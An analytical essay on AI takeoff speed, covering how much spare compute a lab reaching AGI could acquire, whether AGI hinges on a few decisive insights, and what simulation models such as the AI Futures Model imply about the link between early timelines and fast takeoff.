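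A lab can also move chips from experiments to training. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to the final training of its models. If a lab normally trains its best model on a tenth of its chips, it could train a model on ten times as many without new hardware. But it would have to stop the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and it would lose revenue because it would have no chips left to serve customers.

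To gain much more than this, a lab has to get chips from other companies. Anthropic showed in 2026 how quickly a lab with enough money can do so. According to Epoch AI, it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI, and part of another. Colossus 1 has about as much computing power as 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic's spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. It was nearly $10 billion in the third, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

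Some of this money went to higher prices. The cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI suspects that demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the main cause. Even if Anthropic paid 30% more for every chip, it would still have had about two and a half times as much compute in the third quarter as in the first.

A larger expansion requires many more owners to give up their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. They rent some of it to other companies, use some in their own AI labs, and use the rest in products such as search and social media feeds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Google and Meta both credit AI with recent growth in their advertising businesses, so they would want a high price for the chips they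 use there. Customers have also signed long contracts for much of the compute that cloud companies rent out.

A lab with AGI could probably afford to pay a high price for compute. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for its xAI chips, which is at most $50,000 a year, or $5.70 an hour, for each H100's worth of compute. If an H100 could run even one copy of AGI, that copy would do professional work for less than professionals earn in most countries. The lab could offer several times the going rate for compute and still make money, and some customers would give up their contracts at that price.

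Competitors might still refuse to rent out their chips. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and it would have good reason to keep its chips if its own AI were only a few months behind. However, xAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic while the two were competing. A company that has fallen behind may prefer the rent, but one that expects to catch up probably won't. The lab with AGI would therefore have the most trouble getting chips in a close race.

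### Waiting for new chips

A lab can also grow by outbidding others for new chips. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it is always less than a year old, so a lab that bought every new chip for a year would end up with most of the world's compute, even if every other company kept all the chips it had.

Companies can put new chips to work soon after they arrive. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of that year. Chip suppliers can sometimes expand quickly too. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The third-quarter shipments were equivalent to two million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire compute at the end of 2025. The number of chips rose by only about 65%,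 and the rest of the increase came from a more powerful design.

The chips also need buildings and electricity. Colossus 1 grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 200,000 between September 2024 and February 2025. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. OpenAI roughly tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025, from 0.2 gigawatts to 1.9 over the two years.

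These figures make construction look faster than it would be for a lab starting from nothing. Developers had usually found land and electricity long before a site set a record, and a project begun on the day AGI arrived would have to find both before it could start building. A lab could save time by taking over sites that other companies had nearly finished. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic expanded its deal with Amazon, aiming to have a gigawatt of Amazon's chips running by the end of the year.

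Better chips take longer. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold its first H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and its first B200s, the next generation, in the last quarter of 2024. A new chip also spreads slowly at first. Nvidia sold only about 6,000 H100s in that first quarter, and took another five quarters to reach 420,000. As of autumn 2026, Nvidia had recently begun shipping the generation after the B200, Rubin, but Epoch AI found no Rubin sales in the company's accounts up to July.

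AGI could shorten the design work, but factories would still have to make the new chips. Davidson's model assumes that an improvement in chip design takes about a year to have any effect, averaging over designs that do and don't need new factories. It then takes months or years more for the new chips to become a large part of the world's total.

Building more chip factories is the slowest route. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, which doubles it in 16 months, whereas Davidson expected spending on AI chips to take three years to double. But chipmakers can meet some of that demand by switching existing factories to AI chips. Once they have switched all they can, further growth has to wait for new factories to be built.

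If superintelligence follows AGI within six months, new factories will make no difference to the takeoff, and new chip designs will make little. The developer will have to rely on chips that already exist or are about to leave the factory. If takeoff lasts five years, there is time for new designs and new factories to add compute as well.

### How much room is left in late 2026

Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute each of the five leading labs used in December 2025. It puts the world's operational total at roughly 16 million H100s, which gives the following shares:

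| Lab | Compute, in H100s | Share of the world's total | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% | 9-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 10% | 10-fold |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 7% | 13-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 6% | 16-fold |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 4% | 26-fold |

The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, which could have had from 1 million to 2.5 million. If companies took six months to install their chips instead of three, the world's operational total might have been only 12 million, and every lab's share would have been a third higher.

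During 2026 the leading labs probably used up some of this headroom. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their compute over the year while the world's total about tripled. On that forecast, OpenAI would finish 2026 with about 7 million of the world's 48 million H100s, or 15%. Anthropic started with less, but its spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, so its share may now be similar. By this rough calculation, either lab could still increase its compute almost sevenfold by taking over all the world's other chips, equivalent to about two years of ordinary growth.

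The world could also spend more on AI. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. If the arrival of AGI led investors to raise that share to 10%, spending could rise about tenfold, although much of the extra money would at first only push up the price of chips.

Before AGI, companies would find it hard to raise such sums. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to expand further. AGI would make lenders much more willing to fund them, so these companies may be able to spend more than their accounts suggest.

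Forecasters disagree about how quickly the leading labs will take up the rest of the world's AI compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company would use about 10 of the world's 60 gigawatts of AI power in December 2027, which would leave room for a sixfold increase. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects much faster concentration. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will be getting half of all new compute by the end of 2027, according to *By 2028, most of the world's AI compute will belong to just two companies*, a report by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Because he expects each new generation of chips to do three to five times as much per watt as the last, a large share of the new chips soon becomes a large share of the total. If each company had more than a quarter of the total in 2028, neither could increase its compute more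 than fourfold.

### From more chips to faster research

More chips won't speed up research in proportion. Suppose research speed again rises only with the square root of the number of chips, and each lab scales up to all the world's chips. The early lab, which started with 5% of them, gets a speedup of about 4.5 times, and the lab that started with 40% gets about 1.6 times. The early lab multiplies its chips by a factor eight times as large, but its research speedup is less than three times as large. The square root may understate the speedup, though, because extra chips can run both experiments and more copies of the AGI.

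More compute also lets a lab train a larger model, so the lab needs less algorithmic progress to reach the same ability. If superintelligence takes 1,000 times as much effective compute as AGI, a lab that can get 20 times as many chips needs its algorithms to become 50 times as efficient. A lab that can get only 2.5 times as many chips needs them to become 400 times as efficient, which takes three more doublings.

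Those three doublings could take a few months or several years. If AGI doubled algorithmic efficiency every five weeks, as in Davidson's rough estimate, the extra headroom would save the early lab about 15 weeks. If each doubling took a year, the headroom would save three years. Headroom therefore has the largest effect on the length of takeoff when algorithms improve slowly. In a software intelligence explosion, even a lab that already used nearly every chip in the world could reach superintelligence quickly.

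### When headroom runs out

The labs can't outgrow the rest of the industry for long. Epoch AI calculates that once they have no room left to do so, they could keep quadrupling their compute every year only if the world more than doubled its annual capital spending on AI each year. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, even doubling each year would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, the labs' compute growth would slow to the pace of the whole industry around then.

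Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report some evidence that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Slower growth would make any remaining headroom more valuable. If the world's compute grew by only 50% a year, a 2.5-fold increase from taking over other chips would equal more than two years of ordinary growth instead of one.

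The effect on headroom depends on why growth slows. If the labs already use most of the chips and factories can't keep up, there will be little headroom when AGI arrives. If investors stop funding growth while the labs still use only 15% of the chips, most of the headroom will remain.

AGI in 2027 would therefore probably leave more room to scale up compute than AGI in 2029 or 2030. Among later dates, the state of the industry matters more than the year. If spending stays near its peak through the 2030s, the developer of AGI in 2040 would have to wait for new factories and better designs. But if investment collapses in 2029 and companies turn their chips over to other work, AI could be using as small a share of the world's compute when a breakthrough comes in 2040 as it did in the early 2020s, and spending could surge again.

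## Whether a few decisive insights make AGI both sudden and possibly soon

A breakthrough in 2040 might bring investors back and also supply an idea that AGI requires. Some people think AGI requires only one such idea, or a handful of them, and that the many small improvements AI companies make each year do little to bring it closer.

If AGI depends on a few decisive insights, takeoff will probably be sudden. AI would give researchers little help until those insights were found, but soon afterward it could do nearly everything. The step from AGI to superintelligence would probably be fast too, because the chips to run many copies would already exist. But nobody can predict when someone will have the insights, which could come next spring or in 2070.

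### The odds with one missing idea and with five

Suppose that AGI needs one more insight, that researchers have the same chance of finding it in every year until they succeed, and that this takes 20 years on average. The chance that they find it within five years is

1 − e<sup>−5/20</sup> ≈ 22%.

Now suppose that AGI needs five insights, which researchers have to find one after another, and that each takes four years on average. The average total is still 20 years. But in five years we would expect researchers to find only 1.25 insights (5 ÷ 4), and the chance that they find all five is

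1 − e<sup>−1.25</sup> × (1 + 1.25 + 1.25<sup>2</sup>/2 + 1.25<sup>3</sup>/6 + 1.25<sup>4</sup>/24) ≈ 0.9%.

Multiplied by e<sup>−1.25</sup>, the terms in brackets are the chances of finding exactly zero, one, two, three and four insights. The same method gives the odds for other dates:

| AGI arrives | One insight, 20 years on average | Five insights, 4 years each on average |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 22% | 0.9% |
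| Within 10 years | 39% | 11% |
| Within 20 years | 63% | 56% |
| After more than 40 years | 14% | 3% |
| After more than 60 years | 5% | 0.1% |

With five insights, good luck on one tends to cancel bad luck on another, so the total time is usually fairly close to 20 years. Very early and very late dates are both more likely with only one insight.

People who think AGI needs one insight should therefore be more confident of a fast takeoff than of a short timeline. In this example, the chance of AGI within five years is only 22%, but they should expect a sudden takeoff whenever AGI arrives. If AGI takes more than 40 years, progress from there to superintelligence could be especially fast, because so many chips will exist by then.

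The date AGI arrives would also be evidence about how many insights it needed. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking that one insight and five insights are equally likely. The chance that AGI needed only one would then be 96% if it arrives within five years, 35% if it arrives between 10 and 40 years from now, and 82% if it takes more than 40 years. On these assumptions, a very early or very late arrival would be evidence of a sudden takeoff.

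This comparison holds the average total wait fixed at 20 years. If we instead fix the average wait for each insight at four years, needing one insight rather than five raises the chance of AGI within five years from 0.9% to 71%. Someone who learns that fewer insights are missing than they thought, and that each is as hard to find as before, should expect AGI to come sooner and more suddenly.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the missing ingredient

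In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AGI depends on a decisive insight. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights needn't have 95% of the ability of one with all 20. His main example was chimpanzees, which he thinks have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work but much less than 10% of our effect on the world. He reasoned that evolution can't have changed many genes in the time available, so a small change to a brain must be able to unlock many abilities at once. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he had tried to use historical cases to set a lower limit on how much ability a given improvement brings.

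He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes an average of 0.999 further atoms to split, but grows exponentially if the average is 1.001. A tiny improvement in design can therefore make an enormous difference.

Christiano replied that AI developers are trying to make AI useful, whereas evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. If some ingredient helps, developers will add a crude version of it as early as they can. He said that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights, and that sudden leaps mostly happen where few people have been trying. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo greatly improved on earlier Go programs when a large, well-funded team took over from individual programmers. Christiano expected the AI industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time of AGI, which would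 leave few easy improvements.

Yudkowsky answered that an industry can spend a fortune while spending little on the right thing. Companies were investing billions in better software before AlphaGo, and people were spending far more on other ways of travelling when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane.

Yudkowsky saw Christiano's position as a continuation of the one the economist Robin Hanson had taken against him in 2008. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected AI to improve smoothly and one field at a time, with each leading system only slightly ahead of its rivals. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo and the language model GPT-3 had refuted this, but Christiano thought he was exaggerating how far the Go programs had departed from the trend.

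Events since 2021 have mostly matched Christiano's predictions. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large increase in the speed of coding well before AI transformed the world. Yudkowsky said his own model more or less ruled out the trillions in investment that Christiano expected. By 2026, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. But Yudkowsky had also said that even if all this happened, the decisive system could still come from a neglected project outside the mainstream.

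Their views on timing fit the calculation above. Christiano said that if AI were rebuilding the solar system by 2025, some of his important assumptions would have been wrong, since a long series of small gains takes time. Yudkowsky's view was compatible with almost any date. He thought a powerful prototype without profitable predecessors was especially likely if AGI came soon, but he would have been only mildly surprised if AI were a big deal by 2031 and AGI still hadn't arrived.

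### Byrnes's brain-like method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, defends a more specific version of the one-insight view. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that superintelligence will come from a method closer to how the brain learns, and never from language models. His evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, so the algorithm can't be very complicated, though nobody knows how it works.

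Byrnes expects the new method to need about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the best language models in 2022. A single gaming chip might be enough to train AGI, and existing chips could then run hundreds of millions of copies. He guesses that superintelligence will arrive within two years of the first version that seems clearly relevant to AGI, after at most 30 more person-years of research. This estimate doesn't depend on AI improving itself, which would shorten the period further.

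He expects this because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models become useful early by imitating human writing, while a brain-like AI would have to work out most things for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. Getting it to human level would be hard, but it could then improve past that level with little extra research. The difficulty gap between useful AI and AGI would therefore be close to zero for the new method.

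Byrnes is much less sure about the date. He says superintelligence is probably 5 to 25 years away, which is 2030 to 2050 counting from 2025. He doesn't rule out rapid progress, because language models went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. But it is also normal for a scientific problem to remain unsolved for 25 years.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that a weaker version of the method would probably come first. Developers could get useful results from it by combining it with language models or training it by imitation, long before they had an efficient version. He expects someone to use a huge cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

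Greenblatt also estimated from Go programs that it takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman play. Whether this would slow takeoff depends on how much computing power early systems use. Byrnes imagines early training runs using about ten H100 chips, and 300 times as many is 3,000, a tiny fraction of what each leading lab already has. If the first useful version fills a lab's largest data centre, as Greenblatt expects, increasing its computing power 300-fold could take years.

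### Jumps in other technologies

If decisive insights often transform technologies, past trends should contain large jumps. Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts picked as likely to contain jumps, 12 had at least one clear jump worth more than a century of earlier progress. In the average trend, such jumps accounted for 14% of all progress.

Many of the jumps had little to do with insight. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind them. One was a British steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, apparently built because a famous engineer thought it was a good idea. Another was a German gun from the First World War that may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

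Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors are better examples of decisive insights, because both followed important discoveries in basic science. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. After scientists discovered them in 1911, the record for the highest working temperature rose by about 0.4 degrees a year. A theory from 1957 seemed to rule out superconductors much above 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986, researchers found superconductivity in an unexpected kind of ceramic, and the next year a related material worked above 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend. The discovery also sped up later progress, with the record rising by almost 6 degrees a year.

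The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a sudden result. It was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been improving for 16 years, but until then none could fly far enough to compete. A brain-like method could improve unnoticed in the same way, as long as language models remained better at everything people would pay for. Its success would surprise most people, though researchers who had followed the method might expect it.

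Famous advances in AI have produced smaller jumps. AI Impacts found no jump in chess programs between 1984 and 2018 that equaled ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. It also found none from AlexNet, the 2012 program that persuaded many researchers to adopt modern neural networks, although it had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

### How few ideas account for progress in algorithms

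Smooth progress can still depend on very few ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much computing power each one saved. Most reduced the computing power needed by less than half. All the changes they tested together made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

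Two changes helped larger models much more than smaller ones. One was the switch in 2017 from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. An LSTM reads words in order and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly. The other was a better rule, from 2022, for dividing computing power between model size and training data.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold improvement, or about 11.7 doublings. The transformer contributed 352-fold (8.5 doublings) and the better rule another 3.7-fold, which together made up 88% of the doublings. The researchers conclude that progress is less smooth than it looks and may again depend on finding a fundamentally new design.

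This supports Yudkowsky's belief in rare, important ideas, but it also helps explain why Christiano could say that transformers hadn't made the graphs jump much. Most of the progress came from one idea, the transformer, but its benefits took years to arrive. It was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017, and its advantage grew as developers trained larger models.

An idea as good as the transformer might have a more sudden effect today, because developers already have the computing power. If no one had invented the transformer until 2023, developers could have gained the full 352-fold improvement at once. By a rough calculation, the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues counted would have taken almost 30 years to produce the same gain at their average pace.

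These numbers are uncertain. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by modern standards, and a small error in how quickly LSTMs improve with size would greatly change the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better training data, and they stopped at 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. They cite an estimate that training models to reason improved them about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

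Byrnes used these results in a 2026 follow-up, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have raised training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He attributes other progress to better data, tuning for particular chips, and new kinds of training. For example, training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 but $73 seven years later. He suggests this 600-fold saving could be the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning and 8-fold from better data.

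From this, Byrnes infers that researchers quickly get close to the best that a given method can do. If so, a new method wouldn't need decades of small improvements to reach superintelligence. He admits that he has never trained a language model and that this evidence is weak when applied to a different kind of AI.

One reader objected that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* sets aside too much. The reader argued that training with human feedback, or on problems with checkable answers, should count as an efficiency gain because it lets a small model match a larger one without that training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, gives a much higher estimate. It estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing level of ability will fall about 20-fold in a year, with an 80% range from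 2-fold to 200-fold. Even the bottom of that range is well above 30% a year. But catching up may be easier than improving the best models, since developers can learn from systems that already work.

### Progress without a new decisive idea

The most important objection to the one-insight view is that AI has improved greatly since 2017 without another change as large as the transformer. Developers have trained larger models on better data and combined many smaller improvements. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek saved computing power by combining several improvements, and the most important ones worked best in large models.

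If this approach leads to AGI, then AGI requires no missing idea. In 2025, Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like programming software. That looks doubtful now that Anthropic estimates Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research and development.

However, language models could still stop improving before they reach AGI, and a later idea would then matter a great deal. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that such a stall might not delay AGI for long. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important idea within nine years and, in its usual form, a 25% chance within three. It also gives a 25% chance that the idea takes more than 27 years. Alexander expects the idea to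 come sooner than the rule suggests, because there are more researchers than before and AI will increasingly help them.

He doesn't expect it to cause a sudden jump, though. He thinks that AI companies would spend a few months trying ideas they had ignored, and that progress would then continue from where language models had stopped. Byrnes instead expects the new method to start far behind language models and overtake them within about two years.

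If AI helped researchers find ideas three times as fast, the chance of finding one insight within five years would rise from the earlier 22% to 53%. The chance of finding all five would rise by a much larger factor, from 0.9% to 32%. But if AI finds the missing idea, useful AI will have existed well before AGI, and the takeoff from one to the other will have been gradual. AGI could still lead to superintelligence very quickly. Byrnes writes that he wouldn't much care who found the idea, because he is mainly worried about what happens afterwards.

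The success of language models also changes what we should infer if AGI arrives early. Suppose a forecaster considers three possibilities equally likely: AGI needs one new insight, it needs five, or it needs none because developers can reach it by improving existing systems. Suppose also that if no new insight is needed, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years. If AGI then arrives within five years, there is a 68% chance that it needed no new insight and a 30% chance that it needed exactly one.

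## What quantitative models find about the link

Computer models can simulate AI progress many times, with different assumptions about how hard AGI is to build, how much AI helps researchers and how fast companies add chips. Forecasters can then check whether takeoff is unusually fast in the simulations where AI arrives early. The AI Futures Project made this comparison with its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025.

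### From coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model simulates a leading AI company in three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with the automated coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Progress depends on the company's compute, its human staff and the help it already gets from AI. To estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, the original version extrapolated the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR.
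2. **Automating research judgement.** The modellers call this "research taste". It means skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researchers and can do all AI research. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's judgement is when the automated coder arrives, and how quickly that judgement improves.
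3. **Self-improvement.** AI with better judgement gets more out of each experiment, so it finds better algorithms sooner. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which improves its judgement again. This continues until AI reaches superintelligence and, eventually, the limits of what is possible.

Coding matters less as the simulation goes on, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Judgement isn't limited in the same way, because the model multiplies the number of experiments by the quality of the judgement behind them. The fastest takeoffs therefore usually come from rapid improvement in judgement.

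### When each doubling is quicker than the last

Suppose AI does all AI research, and neither its chips nor its coding improves any further, so research speeds up only through better judgement. The ratio *b* is the time one doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If *b* is below 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and research keeps accelerating until it nears some limit. If *b* is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

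The ratio depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times the speed of research doubles whenever the total amount of research done so far doubles. Then

*b* = 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2.

Each doubling of speed needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before, but AI does that research twice as fast because of the previous doubling. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same amount of time.

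An earlier model, made for the AI 2027 scenario, had a *b* of about 0.7. In the AI Futures Model, the median is about 1.2 with the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its creators. If the first doubling takes six months in both cases, the next four go like this:

| Doubling | *b* = 0.7 | *b* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 7.2 months |
| Third | 2.9 months | 8.6 months |
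| Fourth | 2.1 months | 10.4 months |
| Fifth | 1.4 months | 12.4 months |
| Total | 16.6 months | 44.6 months |

Research becomes 32 times as fast in less than a year and a half with *b* at 0.7, and in almost four years with *b* at 1.2. After that, all further doublings together would take less than four months in the first case if nothing stopped them, while the next five alone would take more than nine years in the second.

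In the full model, takeoff can be fast even when *b* is above 1, because the company keeps adding chips. With Lifland's inputs, *b* is below 1 in 38% of simulations, but 43% of simulations go from an automated coder to superintelligence in under three years.

### Why early simulations have faster takeoffs

The value of *b* is below 0.7 in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger milestone than an automated coder) in 2027. A simulation with *b* below 0.7 is therefore about 2.6 times as likely as one with a higher *b* to reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

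The modellers give two reasons for the link. First, some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder. For example, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises slowly, AI's help brings the superhuman coder sooner and then makes takeoff faster. Second, the modellers chose to correlate the inputs for how quickly AI improves at coding with those for how quickly its judgement improves.

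The correlation is an assumption, and we can't tell from the two percentages how much of the difference it causes. It is a reasonable guess, since the same advances in training could improve both coding and the ability to choose what to investigate. But AI could become excellent at coding and remain mediocre at choosing what to investigate, because tests quickly show whether a program works, while it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good one.

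The other reason follows from how the model works, but it also depends on the assumption that conditions before the superhuman coder continue afterwards. If researchers had used up most of the easy ideas by the time the superhuman coder arrived, rapid progress beforehand would be weaker evidence about takeoff.

Simulations in which the automated coder arrives early also have faster takeoffs for a reason that *b* doesn't capture. A user of the model noticed that a shallower trend in AI's coding ability also lengthened the period from automated coder to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the developers then tried two ways of delaying the automated coder until about the start of 2040, and both gave a takeoff of four years and two months. The developer's best explanation was that the company's compute grows more slowly by then.

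In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says growth in both compute and research staff will slow a lot in the 2030s if AGI hasn't arrived. A late takeoff in the model therefore starts with more chips than an early one but adds to them at a slower rate.

### Kokotajlo's doubt

Kokotajlo doubted this result partly because of the chips that will have accumulated by the time a late AGI arrives. He also suspected that the first method to reach AGI would use compute inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement.

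The model represents part of this idea, since a company that automates research late has more chips. However, an automated coder arrives in the model when effective compute reaches a required level. It usually arrives late because that level was high or effective compute grew slowly, so the company needed the extra chips to reach that level.

The model leaves out the possibility that a missing idea suddenly puts a large existing stock of chips to better use. It measures algorithms on a single scale of efficiency, where each improvement is harder than the last, so it can't represent an entirely new method with many easy improvements still to find. The modeled company also divides its compute between training, experiments and AI coders in fixed proportions, so it can't move most of its chips to whatever becomes most useful after a breakthrough.

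The simulations are weak evidence against Kokotajlo's suspicion because they mostly compare worlds in which AI is easier or harder to improve, whereas he was imagining the same breakthrough happening later.

### Did takeoff forecasts move with the dates in 2026?

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI systems had improved faster on METR's measurements than the two forecasters expected. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder from AI that can reliably do three-year tasks to AI that can do one-year tasks.

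Their median dates for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones hardly changed. Kokotajlo sped up his takeoff forecast slightly, which the update calls a minor change.

In the summer, the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain over working without it was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, and the forecasts moved slightly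 earlier overall.

This time takeoff became somewhat slower. The older version let a company benefit from better algorithms without first training a new model. The new version simulates the training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also revised his inputs on research judgement toward a faster takeoff, after early test results suggested that AI's research judgement was improving faster than he had thought.

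The dates moved earlier in both updates, but takeoff got slightly faster for Kokotajlo in one and somewhat slower in the other. The forecasters' shorter timelines in 2026 were therefore not a sign that they had come to expect a much faster takeoff. This is consistent with the correlation between simulations, because the forecasters changed the model itself in the summer, which can make every takeoff slower while early ones remain faster than late ones.

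The gap between two median dates can be a misleading estimate of the length of takeoff. In the interview, Lifland's median dates for the automated coder and for AI that matches top experts were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Suppose, for example, that each of two steps independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, but there is only a 36% chance that both take one year, so the median for the two together is eleven years. Subtracting the median dates would suggest that the second step takes ten years rather than one.

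Lifland's median estimate of the time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with a one-in-five chance of roughly ten years or more. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and he thinks this help would shorten takeoff. Another of the forecasters writes in the summer update that, if the model included it, going from automated coder to top-expert AI would be quite unlikely to take more than five years. Including it would probably weaken the link between timelines and takeoff speed, because simulations with long timelines have slow takeoffs partly for lack of new chips.

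### Models with a fixed supply of chips

Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion, which holds compute fixed, has four main inputs: how much AI speeds up research when it first takes over, how quickly research produces gains (*r*), how far algorithms are from their limits, and how much is lost when many AIs work in parallel. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including the part that came from more chips. Growth in compute during the explosion would raise these figures.

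None of the four inputs is a date, so the model by itself doesn't imply a link in either direction. If AGI comes late and the world has more chips to run it, the speedup at the start could be larger. But researchers would also have had longer to improve algorithms, which would leave less room for further improvement before the limits. Whether a late explosion is bigger than an early one depends on which effect is stronger.

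Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions a common assumption in such models, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separately tracks the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of work it does per chip. Both have to improve quickly. If AI can't take on new tasks, the people doing the remaining ones hold up everything else. If it can take on new tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the company running it has to spread the same chips over more work.

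The share of research tasks that AI can do limits how much it can speed up research, even if it works for free. Under Tadepalli's main estimate of how well progress on one task makes up for slow progress on another, AI that could do half of all research tasks would make research at most about six times as fast. If progress on one task couldn't make up for slow progress on another at all, research would be at most twice as fast.

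Tadepalli holds chips and human researchers fixed and draws the other quantities from ranges based on published estimates. A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the ranges are so uncertain. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of draws.

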